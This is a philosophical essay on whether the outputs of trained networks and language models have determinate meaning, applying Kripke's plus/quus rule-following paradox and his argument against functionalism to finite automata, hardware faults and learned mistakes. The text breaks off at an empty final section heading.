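# Whether the outputs of learned models have determinate meaning when rival standards of correctness fit them

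## The rule-following problem and what a reference standard is

The rule-following problem in the philosophy of language is to explain what makes a word, as someone uses it, mean one thing and not another. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a short book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. Kripke had human speakers in mind, but the problem arises just as readily for machine-learning systems, whose outputs people routinely mark as right or wrong.

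Suppose engineers train a small network to add whole numbers, using only examples in which both numbers are below 57. A user enters 68 + 57 and the network outputs 5. This is a mistake by the standard of addition. But another function matches addition whenever both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. The output is correct by that standard, and the training examples fit both functions equally well. Unless something makes addition the right standard for scoring the network, there seems to be no way to tell whether the network got a sum wrong, got something else right, or produced a numeral that means nothing.

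The *content* of a word, an output or an internal state is what it means or represents, which determines what would make it correct or incorrect. A *reference standard* is the rule, label set or measurement that an evaluator uses to score an output as right or wrong. *Rival standards* are reference standards that give the same scores on the cases seen so far but different scores on others. Content is *determinate* when the facts rule out all but one standard of correctness. Every evaluator chooses a reference standard, but philosophers dispute whether that choice can itself be right or wrong, that is, whether one standard applies to a system's outputs regardless of who scores them.

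### What a learned model is

A learned model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable quantities in it, called weights. Its training data are a finite collection of inputs, usually paired with target outputs. The loss is a quantity that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the targets, and training consists in changing the weights, a little at a time, so that the loss goes down. Write θ for the weights, f_θ for the function they define, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N) for the training examples and ℓ for the penalty on a single mismatch. The loss is then the average penalty:

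L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For a large language model, the input is a stretch of text and the target is the next word or piece of a word. The less probability the model gave to that target, the larger the penalty. Nobody writes the rules of addition or English into the weights.

The formula shows where rival standards come from, because the loss depends on the targets but not on anything else the engineers had in mind when they chose them. If addition and its odd rival assign the same target to every training input, they produce identical training sets, and the training run would be the same. The trained network's output on 68 + 57 then depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the details of the training procedure. Anyone can run the network to find out which standard it meets on that input, but this doesn't settle what makes a standard the one by which the system's outputs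 should be judged.

### Kripke's argument

Kripke's example is a person who has never added any number as large as 57. (Some such limit exists for everybody, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) Asked for 68 + 57, she replies 125. An imagined opponent, the *meaning sceptic*, tells her that she should have replied 5. According to the sceptic, she has always used "+" to mean a function that Kripke calls *quus*:

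x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done is also a correct application of quus. So the sceptic claims that 5 is the answer if she wants to keep using "+" as she did before.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which "125" can be correct. The first is arithmetical, and the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The second is as a reply to "68 + 57", which also depends on which function the speaker's "+" stands for, and the sceptic disputes only this. The problem also arises for words unrelated to numbers. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is. If someone has never seen furniture there, their past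 use of "table" fits both meanings.

Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the challenge is to name that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows the speaker perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour that might bear on what she meant. If she still cannot find a fact that singles out addition, then no such fact exists. The discussion begins with past meaning only because the two parties need a common language, and if nothing settled what she meant by "+" in the past, the same is true of what she means by it now.

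Her past use of the sign is no help, since quus agrees with it by construction.

She might appeal instead to instructions she once gave herself, such as to add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the lot. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant *quount*, which gives the usual number unless the heap was formed by joining two heaps, one of them with 57 or more items, in which case it gives 5. Any further instruction she cites to fix the meaning of "count" consists of more words, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. Either the regress continues or she declares that some last instruction has only one possible interpretation, which leaves unanswered the sceptic's original question of why that should be so.

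A mental image does not settle what she means either. Suppose an image of green comes to mind when she uses "green". Kowalenko's *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox* quotes Kripke's reply, which uses the invented word "grue", here meaning green before a certain time and blue otherwise. An image that is green now is also grue now, so it could equally guide her to call grue things "green", which after the chosen time would mean blue things. If she adds that she meant things of the same colour as the image, the sceptic offers a deviant reading of "same colour" under which something green now matches something blue later.

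The remaining answer appeals to dispositions. A *disposition* here is what a system would output for each input, whether or not the input ever occurs. The speaker had never met 68 + 57 before today, but if someone had asked her, she would have replied 125 and not 5. This fact about her separates plus from the original quus. This answer is the most popular, and Kripke attacks it at greatest length.

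Kripke also rejects appeals to the simplest hypothesis, to machines, to Gottlob Frege's abstract meanings, and to a special feeling that accompanies meaning addition. The remaining option is that meaning addition is a basic state of the speaker, which consists in nothing else. Kripke calls this move desperate but admits that it may in a sense be irrefutable. It leaves unexplained how a state of a finite mind could hold directions for indefinitely many cases, and how its owner could know those directions without working them out. Only the first puzzle applies to a network, since nobody need suppose that a network has such first-person knowledge. Kripke argues by elimination, and his case against this option is the weakest. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) surveyed the debate and defended a view of this kind, on which meaning is real and does not reduce to anything else.

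### Three demands on any answer

The objections to dispositions matter beyond dispositions, because they show what any candidate fact would have to do.

A standard of correctness must cover infinitely many cases. Boghossian points out that if someone means horse by "horse", there are infinitely many truths about where the word correctly applies. It applies to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, for example, and never to cows. A person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases, since some numbers are so long that she would die before reading them. Kripke therefore redefines the rival function so that it agrees with addition on every pair of numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs, which means that everything she would ever say fits both functions.

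A candidate fact must also allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker, Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. Smith seems to mean addition and get it wrong. But if Smith means whatever Smith is disposed to say, then Smith means a function whose value at 19 and 19 is 28, and the answer is right. The same problem arises if we identify what a network's outputs mean with what the network outputs. Any network that seemed to add badly would then be computing some other function without error.

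Finally, the fact must determine what one *ought* to answer. Kripke writes that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". A disposition to say 125 implies that the speaker will say it but leaves open whether she should. This is the most contested of the demands. Some readers take it to mean that words place their users under obligations, and many critics deny that they do. In 1989, Boghossian gave a much weaker reading, on which the normativity of meaning is a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use.

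On the thin reading, the problem arises for a learned model even if the network has no duty to add. The question is whether its outputs are right or wrong by a standard that belongs to them rather than one supplied by an evaluator. The third demand then comes close to the other two, because a fact that fixed the correct answer in every case would already distinguish correct outputs from errors. Kripke also requires the fact to *justify* the speaker in replying 125, so that the reply is not a leap in the dark. It is much less clear whether anything in a network could provide such a justification, and a theory might account for the correctness of outputs without it.

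### Hume, Goodman and two kinds of open question

The sceptic's argument closely resembles two older ones and is easily confused with them. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what entitles people to infer from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, bread has nourished people so far, but why expect the next loaf to? Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the reasoning as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish that assumption, because one can conceive of nature changing course without contradiction, and any argument from experience already relies on it.

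Nelson Goodman sharpened the puzzle in the 1940s and 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a given time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time was green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two predict different colours for emeralds examined later. Saying that the future will resemble the past does not help unless we specify in which respect.

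Hume's and Goodman's puzzles both concern what people may infer. There is a fact about whether the next loaf will nourish and what colour the next emerald is, whatever anyone is entitled to predict. Kripke asks what fact there is to infer about meaning. *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (Hacking, 1993) quotes the passage in which Kripke distinguishes his problem from Goodman's. Goodman's problem is why one should not predict that grass will go on being grue. Kripke's is who is to say that by "green" I did not mean grue in the past, in which case I should now call the sky "green".

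A question is *underdetermined* when the available evidence fits several hypotheses, whether or not some fact decides between them. It is *indeterminate* when no fact decides between them, however much evidence anyone gathers. Before anybody enters 68 + 57 into the network trained on numbers below 57, the evidence underdetermines what it will output, and running it settles the question. If the engineers ran it on every input it can accept and printed the results, they would have nothing left to learn about its behaviour. They could still ask whether the 5 in the printout is a wrong sum, and the sceptic claims that this question has no answer. *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book in the London Review of Books, illustrates the difference with a craftsman's metal ruler. The craftsman might wonder whether the ruler has changed length since the last measurement. It would be a different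 matter to hear that its length on that day was not a fact of that day.

Two groups of philosophers draw the line less firmly. Kowalenko argues that the puzzles of Goodman and Kripke are one puzzle, because both systematically reassign what words refer to, as Hilary Putnam did to argue that nothing fixes reference. The reassignment has to cover a speaker's whole language, and Kowalenko notes a difficulty that Sydney Shoemaker raised. Even if such a language were possible, its speaker and an ordinary speaker could not agree, once the date had passed, on whose prediction had failed. That seems right, and it means that looking at an emerald answers Goodman's question only for people whose colour words already have settled meanings. The two questions about the network remain separate, because the engineers can read the printout in their own language and still disagree about the 5.

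The other dissenter is Hannah Ginsborg. According to Verheggen, she holds that the sceptical problem is fundamentally about knowledge, because the speaker cannot show that she *knows* 125 to be the way to go on from her earlier uses. Most commentators read the argument as metaphysical, and the premises below are based on that reading. On Ginsborg's reading, a good answer would be quite different, because a speaker could know how to go on without any account of what meaning consists in.

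### The argument for learned models

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, replacing the speaker's finite past use with the finite training distribution. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* condenses the original argument to two premises and a conclusion. Combining the two versions gives the following argument.

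1. The examples on which a model was trained, and the outputs that anyone has recorded from it, are finite in number.
2. For any finite set of cases, and any reference standard that fits them, there are rival standards that fit them equally well and give a different verdict on some further case.
3. A model's outputs have determinate content only if some fact about the model, its history or its surroundings selects one of these standards over its rivals.
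4. No fact about the model, its history or its surroundings does so.
5. Therefore the model's outputs do not have determinate content.

Premise 1 is obvious. Premise 2 holds because changing a standard's verdict on a single case outside the finite set produces a rival that still fits the set. This requires only that there be a further case and more than one possible verdict. Premises 1 and 2 together show that the training examples and recorded outputs cannot be the fact that selects the standard. They leave open whether something else is, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. *Kripkenstein's Monster* (Lawson 2025) expresses the thought behind premise 3, that meaning exists only if something rule-like grounds it and can justify correct usage.

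Barman and colleagues consider the reply that training gives a model something like a disposition, since the function it learns assigns probabilities in new contexts as well as old ones. In response, they ask how anyone knows that this is a plus disposition and not a quus disposition, and what justifies assuming that new data will be distributed like the old. These are good questions, but they are about evidence, and the second is Hume's problem of induction. They bear on premise 4 only if all the facts about the disposition would still not determine the standard.

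The same caution applies to the experiments that Barman and colleagues report, in which models that add almost perfectly at the lengths they trained on collapse on longer numbers. Kripke's argument does not predict any behaviour, although the paper describes this collapse as what the plus/quus problem predicts. The argument applies in full even to a speaker who never makes a mistake. The collapse is evidence about which function a model computes, but calling it a *failure* assumes that addition is the reference standard.

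A reader who grants the argument some force can draw any of three different conclusions about how to describe the network that outputs 5 for 68 + 57.

The most drastic view is that the outputs have no content, so the 5 is neither a right answer nor a wrong one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a conclusion of this kind on different grounds, arguing that only speakers' intentions and other attitudes can settle the correct interpretation of an expression on any occasion. Kripke's sceptic would not accept that premise, because intentions also have content and the sceptic asks what fixes it. Boghossian observed that the sceptical arguments rely on features of content and not on facts about what has it, so they threaten anything with content, mental or otherwise. Anyone who wants to use them against language models but not against people therefore needs to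 identify a relevant fact that is true of people and not of models.

A milder conclusion is that the outputs have content, but that it is indeterminate between some rivals. If the facts rule out every function except plus and quus, an output of 7 for 2 + 2 is definitely an error, because both functions give 4. An output of 5 for 68 + 57 is wrong under plus and right under quus, and no further fact settles which applies. How much this matters depends on where the remaining rivals diverge. On the argument about very long numbers, a person's dispositions leave open only rivals that diverge beyond anything a human brain could handle, so everyday arithmetic would be unaffected. A network's indeterminacy may be about as remote if its dispositions count among the facts that select the standard. If only its training examples count, the rivals diverge as soon as a number reaches 57.

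The remaining conclusion, which rejects premise 4, is that the content is determinate but hard to discover. The 5 is either a wrong sum or a right answer to something else, and evaluators may lack the evidence to tell which. On this view the problem is underdetermination, which better tests or instruments could reduce.

### Kripke's own way out

Kripke thought the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". It also undercuts itself, since if it were true, the sentence stating it would mean nothing. He distinguished two ways of avoiding the conclusion. One is a *straight* solution, which is to produce the fact that the sceptic says is missing. The other is a *sceptical* solution, which is to accept that there is no such fact and argue that ordinary talk about meaning never needed one. Kripke attributes a sceptical solution to Wittgenstein, which means giving up premise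 3 of the argument above.

Kripke's sceptical solution replaces the question of what would make "Jones means addition by '+'" true with the questions of when people may properly assert it and what use the practice of asserting it has. They may assert it when Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his mistakes are not too bizarre. Kripke's example of a bizarre mistake is answering "5" to "68 + 57". The practice is useful because people rely on each other to use words in the same way, as when a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". For someone like Robinson Crusoe, considered in complete isolation from any community, there is no difference between seeming right and being right. That difference requires other people who are in a position to disagree. Barman and colleagues point out that this account is awkward to extend to models, because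 a community goes on correcting a speaker, while a benchmark is an unchanging record of verdicts on a fixed set of cases.

The obvious reply is that communities are finite too. Simon Blackburn argued that if one person's dispositions don't distinguish addition from its rivals, neither do everyone's combined, and that whatever seems right to the community will be right for the community. Wright (1984) likewise held that a community is ultimately no better off than a solitary speaker with respect to objective meaning. A further objection applies the sceptic's method to the solution itself. The solution needs a rule for when "Jones means addition" is properly assertible, and that rule has rivals that agree with it up to now and diverge tomorrow. If no fact selects it over them, the solution has assumed the kind of fact it was supposed to do without.

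Wittgenstein specialists mostly objected that the view Kripke presented was not Wittgenstein's. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that Wittgenstein, who had always thought scepticism nonsensical, was unlikely to have built his book around a sceptical problem and then accepted the sceptic's premises. On their reading, the paradox exposes the mistaken idea that following a rule always involves interpreting it, and it disappears once we give up that idea. Verheggen reports that commentators rejected Kripke's interpretation almost unanimously. Kripke had never claimed that it was accurate or endorsed the views he developed in it, and philosophers soon took up the problem for its own sake. Verheggen judges that many of the issues are as unresolved forty years later as they were when Kripke raised them.

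## Kripke's argument about machines, applied to a trained network

One answer to the meaning sceptic is that a speaker means addition by "+" because her brain, like a computer, runs a program for adding. Kripke discussed this idea in a long footnote in his 1982 book and returned to it in public lectures in 1984, speaking for himself and not as Wittgenstein's interpreter. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs Kripke's argument from a transcript.

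Kripke's target was functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the part it plays in a larger system, whatever the system is made of. The usual comparison is with software. The same addition program can run on a mechanical adder, which carries one by turning a gear, or on an electronic adder, which does it by sending a pulse. Functionalists proposed that different physical systems could likewise believe or mean the same thing by having states that play the same part.

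The word "function" can mean what a thing does or what a thing is for. A natural heart pumps blood, and an artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor built it for that purpose. Burgess reads Kripke's remarks as a long commentary on the danger of sliding from one sense to the other. Engineers run the same risk when they use "the function a network computes" to describe what it does, and then judge its outputs by what they want it for. Burgess also doubts that Kripke's argument applies to versions of functionalism that do not liken the mind to a running program. A trained network is a running program, so this doubt does not exempt it from the argument.

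### Finite memory and the size of the table

When someone works out 13 × 14 in her head and answers 182, a functionalist holds that her brain has run a subprogram for multiplication. The functionalist must then explain what makes it that subprogram and not some other. One possible explanation is that it gives the product for any two inputs. Kripke replied that a brain is more realistically compared to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and therefore a fixed memory. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length, but it cannot multiply them.

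A machine with two states can add numbers of any length, because it can take the digits column by column from the right and store only whether to carry. Multiplication needs more memory as the numbers grow. Suppose a machine with k states reads two numbers from the right, one digit of each per step, and writes one digit of the product per step. Let both numbers be 1 followed by m zeros, so that their product is 1 followed by 2m zeros. After reading the two 1s, the machine reads only blanks, and it must keep writing zeros until it writes the product's leading 1 exactly m steps later. But a machine with k states that receives the same input at every step must return to an earlier state within k steps, and from then on it repeats itself. If m is much larger than k, the machine starts repeating while it is still writing zeros, so it never writes the leading 1.

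Language models have the same limitation. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window limits how many it can take in at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats each sequence that could fit in the window as a possible state of the model. Once the window is full, the model drops the earliest token to make room for the next, so the number of possible states is finite however long it runs. Working out a product step by step, as people do on paper, gives a model some memory, but only as much as the window holds.

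With T tokens in the vocabulary and room for K of them in the window, the number of possible inputs is

T + T² + … + T^K ≈ T^K

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, gives its V4 models a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a window of one million tokens, which allows about 128,000^1,000,000, or 10^5,107,210, full-length inputs. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of probabilities in the corresponding table at about 10^9,632, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that most of the inputs are gibberish, since only a few words can sensibly follow any given stretch of text. Excluding the gibberish would still leave the table unmanageably large. If just ten tokens were acceptable at each point, a window of a million would allow about 10^1,000,000 inputs.

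The table is enormous but finite, whereas multiplication is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers. If computing multiplication means giving the product for every pair, no network or brain computes it.

Some networks cannot match even the two-state adding machine. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can recognise exactly the patterns that a finite automaton can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. The adding machine switches back and forth between carrying and not carrying, so a network of this kind, reading the columns in the same order, cannot track the carry through numbers of every length. When Li and Cotterell trained real transformers on a range of patterns, the networks handled longer strings perfectly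 for patterns within the theoretical limit and made errors on the others. The main proof makes the realistic assumption that the network stores its numbers to a fixed precision, but it leaves out the signals that usually mark each token's position in the text.

The network's finite table limits which rival standards can affect how its outputs are scored. If each digit is one token, a million-token window has room for two factors of just under 250,000 digits each and their product. A rival to multiplication that differs from it only for longer factors matches it on every answer the network could produce. Such a rival casts doubt on the claim that the network's "×" means multiplication, but only a rival that differs within the table can change the score of an output.

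### Machines that break down

A functionalist might give up the comparison with finite automata and compare the brain to a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory and can multiply any two numbers. Kripke thought the name misleading. What people call a Turing machine is really a program, an abstract object, and a physical device can only implement it imperfectly. Every real device malfunctions now and then and eventually stops working for good, so its actual outputs don't match the multiplication table all the way up. They match a rival function just as well, and Burgess calls this rival *nultiplication*:

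x nult y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N

x nult y = 0, otherwise

Multiplication and nultiplication both give 182 for 13 and 14. Burgess suggests making N a power of ten safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Numbers of that size are easy to write down, and encryption software multiplies larger ones every day, so the example works better if N has more *digits* than there are particles. Then nobody will ever meet a case where the two functions disagree. What makes a device's activity an attempt at multiplication rather than a successful nultiplication?

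Kripke argues that malfunctioning is not a physical property, in reply to the obvious answer that the device would give the product if it did not break down. Burgess considers this the most crucial point in the whole discussion. A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not describe what things are supposed to do. A device malfunctions only *considered as an implementation of* some program. A machine that returns 0 for very large inputs malfunctions as a multiplier but works perfectly as a nultiplier. An exact claim of malfunction must also specify how the machine's physical states correspond to the steps of the program.

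People overlook this relativity because engineers designed most of the machines they meet to run particular algorithms. A device that just "fell from the sky", in Kripke's phrase, would have no designer's intentions behind it. The same is true of a brain, unless a god designed it and told us its purpose. Without such a revelation, Burgess writes, the brain is "a piece of meat" that one can regard as implementing various programs.

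Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, applies the argument to ordinary computers. He describes a machine's history as a branching tree in which the same event is a normal step in computing one function and a breakdown in computing another. With two readings for each event, ten events allow 2^10, or 1,024, readings of the whole history. He concludes that the problem threatens even the definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations.

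### Hardware faults and learned mistakes

A trained network can go wrong in two ways. A chip may corrupt a number in memory, so that the machine no longer carries out the calculation that the stored weights specify. Or the chip may carry out that calculation exactly but give a bad answer, because training left the network with weights that produce it. The network from the previous section, which learned from sums with numbers below 57 and outputs 5 for 68 + 57, makes the second kind of error if its hardware is working correctly. The two kinds of error can cancel out, as the following cases show.

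| What happens on 68 + 57 | As a run of the stored weights | As addition | As quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights yield 5 and the chip outputs 5 | correct | wrong | right |
| The weights yield 5, but a memory error makes the output 125 | fault | right | wrong |
| The weights yield 125, but a memory error makes the output 5 | fault | wrong | right |

Engineers can detect a hardware fault without knowing what the network is for, by running the same weights on another machine and comparing the results. But this test depends on treating the stored weights as the program. If a disk error altered the file and the chip then ran the altered file correctly, the chip would perfectly implement a slightly different network. Engineers would still call this a fault, because they meant to run the original.

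A network that makes a learned mistake is still computing what its stored weights specify. The output counts as a mistake only if some further standard, such as addition, determines which outputs are correct. The network's physical workings do not provide that standard, but a purpose might. The obvious sources of purpose are the engineers' intentions and the training process, and each needs a separate defence.

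### What a complete record of behaviour would settle

Networks differ in one important way from the speakers Kripke discussed. A person's dispositions change as she learns and tires, and nobody can reset her and ask the same question again. A network with fixed weights doesn't change. If it always outputs the most probable token instead of sampling one at random, the weights and the procedure for running them determine its output for every input in the table. No one could print the table for a large model, but the weights specify it exactly and far more briefly. The larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models has 1.6 trillion weights, far fewer than the table's 10^5,107,210 entries.

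A model's output can depend on how its weights are run. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why commercial systems can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds. Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order, and DeepSeek wrote the software for V4 so that a token's output stays identical, bit for bit, wherever it falls within a batch. Rounding also illustrates Kripke's point about malfunction, because the answer 0 is an error if the program is exact arithmetic but correct if the program is limited-precision arithmetic in the stated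 order.

Once engineers fix these details, the network has fully specified dispositions, and some of Kripke's objections are weaker when applied to it. He objected to claims about what a person would say with a bigger memory, asking how anyone could know what would happen if his brain were "stuffed with extra brain matter". Engineers can often run the corresponding experiment on a network. They can also test it on any particular sum that fits in its context window, including sums absent from its training data.

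None of this shows which function the network *ought* to match. Zekri and colleagues provide a case small enough to inspect completely. They trained a toy model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 inputs. The training text was a string of 40 digits in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was odd or even. They prompted the model with every possible input and wrote out the full table of its outputs. The odd-or-even rule doesn't cover the six inputs with only one or two digits, but the model still assigns probabilities to the next digit after them. One could extend the rule by treating the missing digits as 0s, or as 1s. Both extensions give the same next digit after a single 0, since the sum is even either way, but they disagree after 00, where the sum is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Nothing in the complete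 table shows which extension the model's output after 00 should match.

A dispositionalist could accept this and say that the table is the only standard the model has. Nothing the model did could then be a mistake by its own standard, as with Smith's sums. Engineers could accept that, since they choose a reference standard anyway. But the dispositionalist would be conceding the sceptic's point that no standard of correctness belongs to the outputs themselves.

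### Ideal conditions and the charge of circularity

A better reply counts only the dispositions a system displays under suitable conditions. Boghossian defends this approach against Kripke's complaint that nobody knows what would happen under ideal conditions. Physicists rightly accept that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though nobody knows everything that would be true if real molecules behaved as the ideal gas laws require. But it is hard to say which idealisations are legitimate. As Boghossian notes, a tortoise does not count as able to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster.

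In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that the standard account of computing, with a minor and natural elaboration, can answer Kripke without circularity. Schweizer describes a simple version of the account, in which a physical system performs a computation if its physical structure maps onto the formal procedure. One way to elaborate it is to list conditions of normal operation, such as a range of temperatures and supply voltages, and say that the system computes whatever function it would compute if those conditions held for long enough.

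Buechner (2011) argues in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* that identifying the function a machine computes is circular. What looks like a breakdown may be normal operation if the machine is computing some other function. To find out which function it computes, we have to idealise its behaviour, but how we idealise it depends on which function we take it to compute.

The dispositionalist has the stronger argument about hardware faults. An engineer can state a range of voltages without mentioning addition, and what a chip does within that range is a physical fact. But why that range should count as normal remains an open question. A chip that gives different outputs at low voltage computes one function there and another at higher voltages, and nothing in the physics makes either condition the normal one. The user could stipulate which conditions count, but Buechner (2018) asks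 which user has the authority to do so and leaves the question unanswered.

Learned mistakes are harder for the dispositionalist to explain than hardware faults. The network outputs 5 for 68 + 57 even when its hardware works perfectly, so idealising the hardware doesn't remove the mistake. To get 125, the dispositionalist must also idealise the weights, for instance by supposing that the network had trained on more sums. But more training on quus would have produced more quus answers. Choosing the extra training that leads to addition assumes that addition was already the correct function.

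Barman and colleagues face the same difficulty. They propose that a system that follows a rule should degrade gracefully on harder inputs, apart from "performance issues" such as memory and integer precision. The proposal is sensible if addition is already the standard, but it cannot establish that addition is the standard, because someone who takes the network to be computing quus would not regard an output of 5 as a performance issue.

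Another strategy is to look for circumstances in which a system cannot make mistakes. Boghossian's example is a man who calls horses "horse" but also says "horse" when he sees certain cows on dark nights. If good light rules out such errors, his word could mean whatever he applies it to in good light. The theory has to describe the favourable circumstances without referring to meaning, or it assumes what it is supposed to explain. Boghossian argues that this is impossible, because almost anything can prompt almost any judgement in someone with suitable background beliefs. A man may take a currawong for a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that, or that the Pope is always right and has said that this bird is a magpie. The theory would have to exclude every such combination of beliefs, and there seems to be no limit to how many there are.

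A language model's context plays a similar role to those background beliefs. A false addition table in the prompt, or an instruction to answer 5 whenever a number exceeds 56, may change the model's answer to 68 + 57. There are finitely many possible prompts, so one could in principle list all the favourable ones, which no one can do for a person's beliefs. But choosing them would require knowing what the prompts mean, in order to exclude misleading ones, or which answers are right, in order to exclude prompts that produce wrong answers.

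### One table of voltages, two functions

Even a perfectly reliable device with only a few inputs can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, an electronic gate might have two input wires and one output wire, each at either a low or a high voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high. To treat the gate as performing logic, we have to pair the voltages with the truth values 1 (true) and 0 (false), and we can do this in two ways.

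| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. No test could decide between the two readings, because they predict the same voltages whatever the inputs.

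The AND and OR readings give different descriptions of what the gate has already done, whereas plus and quus give the same answers for past cases and differ only on later ones. Each reading of the gate combines a function with a labelling, which is why Kripke had to mention the correspondence between physical states and the program in his full statement about malfunction.

Arithmetic allows similar relabelling. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the sum, so that 87 and 69 give 56. If we read every digit d as 9 − d, in both the inputs and the output, then in the same run 12 and 30 give 43. On this reading, the network always gives the sum plus one, again keeping the last two digits. A language model's weights operate on numbered tokens, and a separate file pairs the numbers with pieces of text, so the weights alone do not determine which digits the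 model is handling. The file records the pairing that people use, but whether their use settles what the tokens mean depends on facts about the people as well as the network.

The gate does seem to compute a determinate voltage table, with AND and OR as labels that people add. But voltages are not true or false, so the table gives no standard by which an output could be a wrong answer to a logical question. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) devotes a chapter to whether the content of a system's states helps determine what it computes, and considers the objection that computational description is more basic than content. If content does help, explaining the content by appeal to the computation would be circular.

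There are limits on what a device can be said to compute, although Putnam argued that every physical system meeting minimal conditions implements every finite automaton. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* examines that claim. The argument works by pairing the successive states of a rock, which all differ slightly, with the states the automaton would go through, in order. Such a pairing covers only what actually happened. A network's table also covers what it would do with every other input, which rules out most of the programs that somebody might try to read into it, but not the relabelled ones.

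### The same argument applied to brains

Kripke's argument began as an argument about minds, and it applies to brains as well as to computers. Brains have limited memory and break down, and nothing in their neurons specifies which program they are supposed to run. Shagrir points out a strange consequence for the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind: if a brain can implement several complex automata at once, it might have several minds at once. Whatever prevents a network's physical make-up from selecting addition over quus seems to prevent a brain's from doing so too. Anyone who holds that people mean addition and networks do not must therefore name a difference between them that helps to select the standard.

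Burgess remarks in passing that you can ask a person, but not a machine, whether they are multiplying or nultiplying. You can now ask a language model too, and readily get the reply that it is multiplying. The reply is of little use from either a person or a model, because it leaves open what the word "multiplying" means. Burgess goes on to ask what makes the word mean multiplication when he uses it, and the same question arises about the model's use.

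Unlike a brain, a network was also designed by engineers who wanted it to add, and this difference favours the network. But if its standard of correctness comes from what the engineers intended, their intentions must already have determinate content, so the human case has to be solved first.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a social practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. It is not obvious that networks fail this test, since people correct their outputs during training and sometimes afterwards. The proposal also faces an objection raised against Kripke's own solution, that a community's dispositions are as finite as an individual's. Social practice is relevant only if it selects addition for people in a way that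 it does not for networks.

Burgess argues that an account of meaning will be inadequate if it leaves out feelings. He infers this from the fact that people who have to fill in a customs form in a language they don't understand tend to become puzzled or even distressed. If he is right and networks feel nothing, they may lack something that meaning requires. But a feeling of understanding could accompany quus as easily as plus, so it would not explain how people come to mean plus rather than quus.

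The parity argument has least force against philosophers who, like Boghossian, hold that the content of thoughts is a basic fact, not reducible to physical or functional facts. They need not find a physical feature of the brain that selects addition, and they can consistently hold that people's thoughts have content while a network's states have none. They would still need a reason to treat the two differently, and the physical failure of networks to fix a function would not provide one, because brains fail in the same ways.

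## Whether training history, causes or interpretation can pick out one standard

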